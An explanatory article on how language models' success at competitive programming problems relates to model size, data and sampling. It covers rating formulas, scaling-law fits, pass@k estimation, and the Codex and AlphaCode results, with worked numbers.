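# Does competitive programming ability scale predictably with model size and training data?

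## Contest problems, ratings and scaling curves

Competitive programming is a mind sport in which contestants write short programs to solve set problems within a time limit. It began in the 1970s. Its best-known events are the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students. The website Codeforces holds weekly contests that draw tens of thousands of entrants. Since 2021 AI researchers have given the same kind of problem to language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of text from very large collections of writing and code. Contest problems suit this use because they are hard, organisers write new ones for every contest, and a computer can mark the answers.

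Larger models, and models trained on more data, have tended to solve more contest problems. It is harder to say whether anyone could have predicted how many more. That depends partly on what counts as solving a problem and partly on which curve a researcher fits to the results.

### A contest problem

Contestants usually get between five and ten problems and about three hours, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DeepMind's code-writing system. The paper prints one Codeforces problem, "Backspace", in full. The program receives two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s from the first letter to the last, but can press Backspace instead of typing any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if t can be the result and NO otherwise.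 For s = "ababa" and t = "ba", the answer is YES, because pressing Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters leaves "ba". If t is "bb" instead, the answer is NO.

With five letters, a program could try all 32 combinations of typing and deleting. But the number of combinations doubles with every letter, and s may be 100,000 letters long, so trying them all would take far longer than the two seconds allowed. The program is also limited to 256 megabytes of memory. A faster method reads both strings from the end. If the last letters match, cross out both. If they differ, the last letter of s must have been a Backspace press, which also removes the letter before it, so cross out two letters of s and continue. If every letter of t has been crossed out, the answer is YES. This takes at most 100,000 steps, which fits easily within the time limit.

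The contestant sends the program to a server, which runs it on hidden tests. The statement of "Backspace" shows four tiny examples, but there are more than a hundred hidden tests, some with far longer strings. The program fails if it gives a wrong answer or exceeds the time limit on any test, though the contestant can try again with a penalty. A nearly correct program therefore scores no more than an empty file, and this all-or-nothing marking considerably affects the shape of scaling curves.

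### Difficulty and rating

Codeforces gives "Backspace" a difficulty of 1500. Difficulties run from 800 to 3500, the range that a Codeforces user, Remosk (2023), in *How did codeforces calculate the difficulty of the problems?*, states, and they share a scale with the ratings of human contestants. When Mike Mirzayanov, the site's founder, introduced them, he explained that a contestant whose rating equals a problem's difficulty has roughly an even chance of solving it in a typical round. For other pairings the chance follows a formula that Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, print in full:

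P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

Here r is the contestant's rating and d is the problem's difficulty. If the two are equal, P is 50%. P falls to 1/11, or 9%, when the difficulty is 400 points above the rating, and to 1/101, or about 1%, when it is 800 points above. A contestant rated 1100 therefore has a 9% chance of solving "Backspace", and one rated 1900 has a 91% chance. The 400 comes from the Elo system in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one (*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, *Chance*).

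Codeforces uses the same kind of formula to compare contestants. In his original post on ratings, Mirzayanov used it for the probability that one contestant finishes above another, and called the system "very close to the Elo rating". Researchers can therefore rate a language model in two ways. Zhou and colleagues used which problems the model solved. OpenAI's researchers, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), used the places their models would have taken in past contests.

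*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a set of contest problems that olympiad medallists annotated, gives a rough guide to what difficulty ratings mean in practice. A world-class contestant typically needs about 15 minutes to solve a problem rated up to 2000, using textbook techniques. Problems rated between 2000 and 3000 require combining two or more known algorithms with some nontrivial mathematical reasoning. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve problems rated above 3000, and sometimes even the strongest contestants fail to solve them during the contest.

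These difficulties are estimated from human behaviour, and some of them are odd. Remosk points to a problem with a difficulty of only 2700, even though just three strong programmers had solved it. One of the three had a rating of about 2000 at the time, which Remosk thought was far below his real level and probably explained the low difficulty. A commenter under Mirzayanov's post complained that a problem with a difficulty of 2500 was "rather 1500", and was rated too high because contestants had been too lazy to read its long statement. A long statement does not put off a language model in this way, so a human difficulty may be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model.

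A score must account for problem difficulty. A plain count of solved problems gives a trivial problem the same weight as one that challenges the best human contestants, as *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) points out. A solve rate, the share of a set of problems that a system solves, therefore means little unless you know which problems are in the set.

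### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Current models have billions. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". Training data is usually measured in tokens.

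Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, this is roughly 6 × N × D. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 12 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 2.16 × 10²² operations.

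During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69, and at one quarter it would be 1.39.

Loss is the quantity for which scaling is best understood. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out the standard formula, known as the Chinchilla law:

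L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains at any scale, because nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, E, α and β from many small training runs. Using a much larger model with the same training text can shrink the second term towards zero but doesn't change the other two, so there is a limit to how much size alone can reduce the loss.

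The law also assumes that the model trains on each token only once. That is a problem for competitive programming, where good material is scarce. Li and colleagues' collection for AlphaCode had 13,328 training problems, a tiny amount compared with the code on the public internet. Developers can train a model on the same material several times, but in experiments on ordinary web text with models of up to a billion parameters, Lovelace and colleagues found that the damage from repetition grows with each pass and appears sooner in larger models. "More data" can therefore mean new problems or more passes over old ones, which have different effects.

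A model with low loss can also still fail to write correct programs. Suppose, crudely, that a solution needs 200 tokens, that each must be exactly right, and that errors are independent. With a 10% error rate per token, the program practically never works. At 1% it works 13% of the time, and at 0.1% it works 82% of the time. Real problems allow more leeway, because there are many ways to write a correct program. But the calculation shows how a steady fall in the error rate per token can produce almost no solved problems for a long time and then many.

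### Three shapes of curve

Three curve shapes are common in scaling studies. The invented numbers below illustrate each one as scale, such as parameter count or compute, grows tenfold at each step.

| Scale | Power law (loss above its floor) | Log-linear (solve rate) | S-shaped (solve rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 15% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 35% | 91% |
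| 10,000 | 0.05 | 45% | 99% |

In a power law, each tenfold increase in one quantity multiplies another by the same factor. This appears as a straight line on a graph whose axes are both logarithmic, so that each equal step along them multiplies the value. The loss of code models roughly follows a power law. In the paper on OpenAI's Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that loss scaled with the number of parameters raised to the power −0.13, so a model ten times larger had about 26% less loss. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports nearly straight lines of the same kind across 117 models.

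In a log-linear relation, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, here ten. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they had AlphaCode generate more programs per problem. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely because a solve rate cannot exceed 100%.

An S-shaped curve starts flat, climbs steeply through the middle and flattens again near the top. Chen and colleagues found one when they plotted Codex's success on short Python exercises against the logarithm of model size. The rating formula also gives an S-shaped curve when the problem stays fixed and the contestant's rating rises. The S-shaped column in the table is calculated the same way, with the odds of success improving tenfold at each step.

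Over a short range, the three curves can be impossible to tell apart. If a laboratory has measured only the first two S-shaped values, 1% and 9%, all three fit its data exactly. For the next model, a log-linear curve gives 17% (another 8 points), a power law gives 81% (another ninefold increase), and the S-shaped curve gives 50%. A laboratory that starts one step later, with 9% and 50%, and fits a log-linear curve will correctly forecast 91% for the next model, but its forecast for the model after that will be 132%, which is impossible.

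### Counting attempts

A language model can answer the same problem many times and write a different program each time, so a solve rate also depends on the number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k programs is correct. Running exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the s correct ones, and computed for each problem

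pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. The average over all problems is the score.

Say a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 2 are correct. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain no correct program. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

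Chen and colleagues showed that calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate gives a biased estimate. With 2 successes out of 10, this shortcut takes the success rate as 0.2 and puts the chance of at least one success in five tries at 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. To see the bias in a small case, suppose the true success rate is one half, so that the true pass@2 is 75%, and a researcher draws just two programs. A quarter of the time both fail and the shortcut gives 0%. Half the time one succeeds and it gives 75%. A quarter of the time both succeed and it gives 100%. The average is 62.5%, which is too low. The formula with C gives 0%, 100% and 100% in the same three cases, which averages to the correct 75%.

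Pass@k overstates how well a system would do in a contest, though, because choosing the best of the k programs would require knowing the hidden tests. Li and colleagues therefore also used 10@k, which lets the system generate k programs but submit only 10. If a system writes 1,000 programs and exactly one is correct, the problem counts as solved under pass@1000, but ten random submissions would include the correct program only 1% of the time. The system can greatly improve those odds by first running all 1,000 on the examples in the problem statement, which any contestant can see, and discarding those that fail. This step removed about 99% of AlphaCode's programs. At that rate, about ten of the 1,000 would remain, including the correct one. Pass@k is therefore an upper limit on 10@k, and the gap between them depends on how well the system chooses which programs to submit.

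### What "predictable" can mean

Researchers sometimes call a model's performance predictable when they mean only that it rises with scale. Every solve-rate column in the table above rises, which is useful to know, but nobody could tell from the rise alone whether the next model will solve 17% of the problems or 81%.

People who call scaling predictable often mean that a smooth curve passes close to the points already measured. The S-shaped curve for Codex is an example, because Chen and colleagues already had the results for all their model sizes when they described it. A good fit is evidence of regularity, but it is also easy to get with a flexible enough curve and few enough points.

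The strictest meaning of predictable scaling is that a curve fitted beforehand, only to smaller models, gives the right value for a larger one. A laboratory needs such a forecast before it pays for the larger model, and in this sense the question about competitive programming can be answered. Forecasts of this kind are common for loss. Lovelace and colleagues tested them separately from fit. They first checked how well several scaling laws described existing runs, then trained the model that was optimal under each law for a given budget and compared the results. In one case, the optimal choice was 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data under the Chinchilla law, but 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under their own law. The larger model had clearly lower loss.

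Solve rates are harder to test this way because large models are expensive, so researchers often run a backtest: they fit the curve to cheaper models and compare its prediction with the most expensive model's actual result. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, did this with pass@k on arithmetic word problems from school mathematics. A curve that treated parameters and tokens as separate inputs fitted the whole range of models more tightly than one that used only total compute, but it was not significantly better at predicting the largest model. Although the test did not cover programming, its result suggests that a close fit is not proof that a curve will predict well.

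A backtest is weaker evidence than a forecast published before the training run, because researchers who already know the result can unintentionally choose a formula that reproduces it. A forecast for a model with twice the compute of the largest one measured is also much safer than a forecast for one with a thousand times as much.

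## Codex, 2021: smooth gains on short functions, almost none on contest problems

Codex was a family of eight language models that OpenAI trained to write Python in 2021. The models differed in little besides size, which ranged from 12 million to 12 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues started with GPT models, which had already learned to predict ordinary text, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on code from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The team filtered out files that looked auto-generated, which left 159 gigabytes of Python, and trained for 100 billion tokens.

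These results don't show the effect of more data, because the data stayed fixed. Model size and training compute grew together, so their effects can't be separated.

On Python files held back from training, the loss followed a power law:

L = (N / 5.92×10⁷)^−0.13

N is the number of parameters, excluding the table that turns tokens into numbers. Multiplying N by 10 cuts the loss by about 26%, and halving the loss takes about 200 times the parameters. By this formula, the loss is about 1.23 for the smallest Codex and 0.50 for the largest, so the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rises from 29% to 61%.

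### HumanEval

Chen and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. They wrote new problems because the models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public projects contained solutions to Codeforces problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 tests check whether the code works.

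The largest Codex model succeeded in 90% of attempts at writing a function that adds one to every number in a list. It succeeded in 17% of attempts at a function that sums the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. When given a function that scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three, it wrote the function that unscrambles it in only 0.5% of attempts.

A contestant would find all of these easy, because each description specifies what to compute and a few lines of code are enough to do it. HumanEval mostly measures whether a model can turn a clear instruction into correct Python. To solve "Backspace", by contrast, a contestant has to find a method that is fast enough.

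| Codex parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 25 million | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| 42 million | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679 million | 16.2% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

Scores rose with every increase in model size. Chen and colleagues described these scores as S-shaped. The upper bend is just visible in pass@100, where going from 679 million to 2.5 billion parameters added 19 points and the larger jump to 12 billion added only 13. Pass@1 shows no levelling off. Xu, Alon and colleagues plotted three of the same models in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) and saw a straight line.

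A straight line seems to fit the pass@1 scores better than an S-shaped curve. A line through the scores of the smallest and largest models rises about 9 points per tenfold increase in size and gives 14.5% at 300 million parameters, close to the actual 13.2%. The simplest S-shaped curve through the same two points, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 7.6% at that size. A lower ceiling would bring it closer, but the scores aren't enough to determine where that ceiling should be. For a model with 120 billion parameters, the line predicts 38% and the simple S-shaped curve predicts 52%.

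The curve also held only for this training recipe. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters and no code fine-tuning solved none of the problems. GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model trained on text and some code, scored 11.6%, less than a Codex model one-twentieth its size. Xu and colleagues also tested CodeParrot, which was trained on 26 billion tokens of Python, and it did no better with 1.5 billion parameters (3.6%) than with 110 million (3.8%).

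### The same model on contest problems

For *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from Codeforces, Kattis and similar sites and sorted them into introductory, interview and competition levels. A programmer with a year or two of experience can solve most introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string. Interview problems need more thought about algorithms, and competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests. The test half of the collection has 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems. To solve a problem, a program has to pass all of its tests, an average of 21.

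| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 1.00% | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 1.30% | 0.70% | 0.00% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 3.90% | 0.57% | 0.00% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Codex, 12 billion, pass@1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Codex, 12 billion, pass@1000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

Hendrycks and colleagues produced the first four rows. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-Neo on the training half of APPS but gave GPT-3 only two worked examples with each question. GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 test problems, fewer than a GPT-2 model with less than a thousandth of its parameters. About 59% of its answers to introductory problems were not valid Python, compared with 3% for GPT-Neo.

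Chen and colleagues tested Codex on APPS. The model that solved 29% of HumanEval on the first attempt solved 4% of the introductory APPS problems and almost none of the others. It did worse than GPT-Neo on the interview problems, though the comparison is a little unfair because Codex had not been fine-tuned on APPS and the researchers had set it to produce varied programs, which helps over many attempts but hurts on a single one.

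A pass@1 of 0.02% means one program in 5,000 was correct. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 3.23% of competition problems, or about 32 of them. If all the problems had been equally hard, 1,000 attempts at 0.02% each would have solved about 18%. The successes must therefore have clustered on a few relatively easy problems, with most of the rest out of reach. If programs that gave no wrong answers but ran out of time had counted as correct, the share of problems solved would have risen to 5.85%.

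Some of the 32 may not be real solutions either. Some APPS problems have only two tests, and a program can pass those by luck if the only possible answers are YES and NO. When Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 such problems that GPT-Neo had apparently solved, eight of the programs were wrong.

### The floor effect

All four models in the original APPS study scored 0.00% on competition problems. This is a floor effect, in which the true success rates may differ but are all too low for the test to measure. The only curve that fits these scores is a flat line at zero, which would predict that no model will ever solve a competition problem.

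If three hypothetical models succeeded on 0.002%, 0.02% and 0.2% of attempts, they would solve an average of 0.02, 0.2 and 2 problems with one attempt at each of 1,000 problems. The first would score zero 98% of the time and the second 82% of the time, so a tenfold improvement would usually not show up in the scores. Even the third, with a success rate a hundred times that of the first, would score zero about one time in seven.

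The HumanEval curve rises smoothly because even the smallest Codex could solve a few of the benchmark's problems. Neither that curve nor the rest of the 2021 data shows how large a model would need to be to start solving contest problems.

Partial credit might show progress that is missed when only complete solutions count. Hendrycks and colleagues also measured the share of tests passed, which on competition problems rose from 4.4% for the smallest GPT-2 to 6.5% for GPT-Neo. But a program can pass some tests without solving the problem, for example by always printing NO. Chen and colleagues counted only complete solutions.

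Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the all-or-nothing score but made many more attempts. They generated answers to each problem until one or two were correct, stopping after about 100,000 attempts, and divided successes by attempts to get a success rate. Small models that would normally score zero had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

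The curve they fitted follows from the power law for loss. If the loss on every token of a correct answer shrinks in proportion to N^−α, the chance of getting all the tokens right is

P = exp(−c × N^−α)

where c is larger for longer or harder answers. Suppose that c × N^−α is 10 for some model, and that α is 0.13, as in the Codex loss law. The success rate is then 0.005%. It rises to 0.06% for a model ten times larger, then to 0.4% and 1.7% after two further tenfold increases. On a test of 1,000 problems, with one attempt at each, the first two models would probably both score zero or close to it, although the underlying curve is perfectly smooth.

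Hu and colleagues fitted this formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the HumanEval score of a model with 2.4 billion. With a separate curve for each problem, they predicted 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%. The precision was partly luck, because for a second series of models they predicted 4.40% and got 4.28%. When they used a single curve for the whole problem set, their predictions were worse, at 6.55% for the first series and 5.19% for the second. Some hard problems had too few successes to fit a curve, so the researchers estimated the success rates on those problems from the model's loss on a known correct answer. The target model was only 1.6 times larger than the biggest model in the fit, so this forecast was much easier than one from GPT-Neo to a model that wins contests.

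In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address the problem that near-zero scores "give no trend to extrapolate". They show models part of a worked solution, measure how accuracy rises as they reveal more of it, and fit one curve to both model size and the amount of help. The curve's value at zero help is the predicted score without hints. In one of their examples, on competition mathematics, this prediction was within 3 points of the largest model's true score of 12%, whereas a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest models in the family predicted almost 100%. They tested the method on mathematics and on a general exam of very hard questions, but not on programming.

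### Log-linear gains at Google

Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, tested Google models across a wider range of sizes, from 244 million to 137 billion parameters. They avoided contest problems because models had done poorly on them, and the researchers suspected that the problem statements obscure the algorithm a solver needs. Their own set, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, has 974 tasks for beginners, each with a short description and three tests.

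Each model wrote 80 programs for each of 500 test problems. The share of problems that at least one program solved rose log-linearly with model size, reaching about 60% for the largest model with no sign of slowing. Only the share of all programs that were correct shows how reliable a single answer is, and it also rose with model size, but less predictably.

Small changes to the wording and tests also moved the scores a great deal. On 100 problems, a model with 68 billion parameters went from 48% to 61% when the researchers cleaned up both. A model twice that size scored 63% on the original versions, so the cleanup raised the score almost as much as doubling the parameters did. Such fragility is common in scaling studies. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published data on how task scores relate to loss and found that a linear trend fitted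 closely in only 39% of cases.

### What better training problems were worth

Chen and colleagues tried different data in one experiment. Most Python on GitHub isn't written as standalone functions with descriptions, so they collected training problems in that form. About 10,000 came from contest and interview-preparation sites. Roughly 40,000 more came from open-source projects, where they recorded each function's inputs and outputs while the project's own tests ran. They then had Codex attempt every problem 100 times and discarded those it never solved, because they were either ambiguous or too difficult.

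Fine-tuning on the remaining problems raised pass@1 on HumanEval by an average of 6.5 points across model sizes. The largest model went from 28.8% to 37.7%, about as much as the straight line gives for a tenfold increase in parameters. Chen and colleagues reported that, overall, the fine-tuned models matched ordinary Codex models ten to a hundred times their size.

That is a large gain from 50,000 problems, but it was measured on HumanEval, and the practice problems were formatted to match it. The filter had also removed every contest problem that Codex couldn't already solve at least occasionally.

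Austin and colleagues saw an even stronger effect on simple math word problems that called for a short program. Without fine-tuning, their model with 8 billion parameters solved 12.5% of them and the one with 137 billion solved 33.4%. After fine-tuning on about 19,000 examples, they solved 74.7% and 81.2%. Fine-tuning helped far more than a seventeenfold increase in size, and it narrowed the gap between the two models.

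### After 2021

Newer models have made HumanEval too easy to be useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) names it as a test that saturated rapidly, with the best models scoring almost the same. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025), a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored between 86% and 96%, depending on the prompt. At 9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, reaching even 86% would have required a model more than two million times larger than the biggest Codex, but this Qwen3-Coder is only two and a half times larger. Leaked answers may have helped, as HumanEval has been public since 2021, but much of the difference must come from the data and training methods that the Codex experiment held fixed.

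Scores on the competition problems in APPS also rose from near zero. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, lists a score of 23.3% for GPT-4 with a prompting method from 2023. Smaller models now score high enough for the effect of size to be visible. On 300 APPS problems of mixed difficulty, *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) reports a pass@1 of 19.7%, 28.7% and 35.7% for versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97% of a set of 300 competitive programming problems on the first attempt in *VeriContest* (2026), which leaves later models almost no room to score higher.

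## AlphaCode, 2022: solve rate against model size, data and number of samples

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to solve enough contest problems for researchers to draw useful scaling curves. Li and colleagues trained five models with between 284 million and 41.1 billion parameters and plotted the solve rate against model size, training compute, fine-tuning data and the number of programs generated per problem. This is still the fullest published scaling study on contest problems. In ten simulated Codeforces contests, the system finished in the top 54.3% of entrants on average, which Li and colleagues converted into a rating of 1238.

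### From a problem statement to ten submissions

The models first learned from 715 gigabytes of GitHub code in twelve languages, about 41% of it C++ and 8% Python. They learned to write fluent code but learned little about solving problems. After pretraining alone, the model with 1 billion parameters solved none of the validation problems in 13,000 attempts at each.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on CodeContests, their collection of contest problems. Its 13,328 training problems have an average of about 920 human submissions each, most of them wrong. A few lines above each problem give its difficulty, the kinds of algorithm that suit it, the programming language, and whether the submission that follows is correct. The model can learn from wrong programs without imitating them because the correctness line is always set to "correct" when it is given a new problem.

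Ordinary training penalises a model for assigning low probability to any human solution, even though a contestant needs only one working program. Li and colleagues therefore used a method called GOLD, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The model can then improve at approaches it has partly learned and largely ignore the rest.

AlphaCode generates up to a million programs, or samples, for each new problem, half in Python and half in C++. Contestants can't see a problem's difficulty rating or algorithm tags during a contest, so the system fills in random ones, which makes the samples more varied. With the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing new random tags for every sample worked as well as supplying the true ones (solve rates of 13.5% and 13.3%).

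AlphaCode first discards the roughly 99% of samples that fail the examples in the problem statement. On about one problem in ten, no samples pass. On others, thousands remain, and many do the same thing in slightly different code. To avoid submitting duplicates, AlphaCode runs the remaining programs on 50 new test inputs written by a second model, then groups the programs that give the same outputs on every input. A large group is more likely to be correct, because correct programs tend to give the same outputs while incorrect ones can fail in many ways. AlphaCode submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, until it has used its ten submissions.

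AlphaCode solved "Backspace", for example, with the backwards method described earlier.

### More samples

The table gives solve rates on the 117 validation problems, all published after the training data. Each problem is worth 0.85 points.

| Samples per problem | 1 billion parameters | 9 billion | 41 billion | 41 billion, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
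| 10,000 | 17.3% | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

"Clustering" is the grouping step. Without it, the system picks its ten submissions at random from the programs that pass the examples. On a separate test set of 165 later problems, the 41-billion-parameter model with clustering solved 29.6% using 100,000 samples.

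Li and colleagues describe these curves as approximately log-linear, but without clustering, each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before. For the 41-billion-parameter model, the gains are 7.0, 4.3 and 3.6 points. A straight line through its first two scores predicts 37.9% at a million samples, which is 6.1 points, or about seven problems, too high. The same method gives a prediction 3.9 points too high for the 9-billion-parameter model and 2.9 points too high for the smallest of the three. A forecaster who also had the score at 100,000 samples and assumed that the latest gain would repeat would have predicted 32.5% for the largest model, within one problem of its actual score.

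Small differences in slope greatly change how many samples a higher solve rate would require. At 3.6 points per tenfold increase in samples, getting from 31.8% to 50% would take about 100 billion samples per problem. At 7 points, it would take 400 million. Both are impractical, given that the simulated contests already assumed 7,500 of Google's AI chips running for the whole contest.

The limit of ten submissions explains part of the bend. Pass@k has no such limit, and its curve stays closer to a straight line. With more samples, more wrong programs also pass the example tests, so ten chosen at random are more likely to miss the correct ones. Clustering recovers some of this loss, adding 2.4 points at a million samples for the largest model and 4.2 for the 1-billion-parameter one.

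The curves for weaker systems steepen instead. A model with no pretraining solved 4.5%, 7.0% and 10.5% of problems at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. Its second gain was larger than its first, so a straight line through the first two scores would have underestimated the third. Curves that steepen when few problems are solved and flatten when more are solved look like parts of an S-shape, with the log-linear stretch in the middle.

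A larger model can also reach a similar solve rate with far fewer samples. The 41-billion-parameter model solved 23.9% of problems with 10,000 samples, almost the same as the 1-billion-parameter model with a million. The larger model uses about 37 times as much compute per sample but a hundredth as many samples, so its total test-time compute is about 37% of the smaller model's.

### Larger models and more training compute

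The models differed in both size and training data. The last column below uses the rule 6 × parameters × tokens, which is only approximate here because AlphaCode's models have separate parts for reading the problem and writing the program.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 284 million | 354 billion | 1,250 | 0.6 × 10²¹ |
| 1.1 billion | 590 billion | 540 | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
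| 2.8 billion | 826 billion | 300 | 14 × 10²¹ |
| 8.7 billion | 1,250 billion | 140 | 65 × 10²¹ |
| 41.1 billion | 967 billion | 24 | 240 × 10²¹ |

Li and colleagues meant to train larger models on more tokens, but they ran short of computing resources and stopped training the largest one early. They trained it on fewer tokens than the model about a fifth of its size.

At a million samples, going from 1 to 9 billion parameters added 5.9 percentage points to the solve rate, and going from 9 to 41 billion added 1.7, or two problems. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters fell from 6.6 points to 2.5. The size curve is hard to interpret because increasing model size may have been helping less, or the largest model may have needed more training. The gain per tenfold increase in compute fell less, from 4.8 points to 3.0.

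Compute also predicts the largest model's solve rate better than parameter count does. A log-linear curve through the 1- and 9-billion-parameter models predicts 34.5% when plotted against parameters and 32.8% when plotted against compute. The actual rate was 31.8%, so the compute forecast missed by about one problem. It was also one to two percentage points too high at every other sample budget. This was an easy test, though, because the largest model used less than four times the compute of the second largest.

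The 1.7-point gap between the two largest models could also be due in large part to chance, because Li and colleagues could fine-tune each of them only once. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model at least three times and averaged the results, with a 95% interval of 23.1% to 24.4% at a million samples. The largest model also scored higher on the test set, but that comparison used the same two runs, so it doesn't rule out chance.

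The overall solve rate also averages over problem types that scaled very differently. With 10,000 samples, the solve rate on graph problems, which concern networks of connected points, rose from 0.2% for the smallest model to 16.6% at 9 billion parameters, then fell to 13.6% at 41 billion. On dynamic programming, a technique that builds a solution from the answers to smaller subproblems, it rose only from 4.5% for the smallest model to 8.8% for the largest. Solve rates fell between the two largest models on four of the ten most common problem types.

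### What data and training methods added

For the pretraining comparison, Li and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter model without clustering and gave it the same fine-tuning each time, with one exception.

| Pretraining data | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Python code from GitHub | 5.8% | 11.1% | 15.5% |
| Mostly ordinary text (MassiveText) | 9.7% | 16.1% | 21.2% |
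| GitHub, all twelve languages | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% |

The exception is the Python-only model, which also had Python-only fine-tuning and wrote only Python. It had less than a tenth as much code to learn from as the model in the last row, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety. MassiveText, a general collection that includes some GitHub code, was clearly worse than the full GitHub collection at 1,000 samples but almost equal at 100,000. The apparent value of a dataset therefore depends on the number of samples.

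Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data in an early version of the same model. Adding problems and adding solutions per problem both raised the solve rate, but adding problems helped more. That makes sense when each problem already has hundreds of solutions, since one more will usually repeat a known method, whereas a new problem may need a different one. However, new problems are harder to get, because somebody has to invent them.

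Training methods mattered at least as much as size. The next table starts with plain fine-tuning of the 1-billion-parameter model and adds one change per row.

| Change | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.7% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| + guessing hidden words in the problem text | 6.6% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| + tempering, which reduces overfitting | 7.7% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
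| + algorithm tags and difficulty | 6.8% | 13.7% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| + learning which submissions are correct | 10.6% | 16.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| + GOLD | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| + clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

Together, these changes added 8.8 points at a million samples. Increasing the parameters 37-fold, from about 1 billion to 41 billion, added 7.6 points. The benefit of these changes also depended on the number of samples. Training the model to recognize correct submissions added 3.8 points at 1,000 samples but only 0.8 at a million. Clustering did not help at 1,000 samples but added more than any other change at a million.

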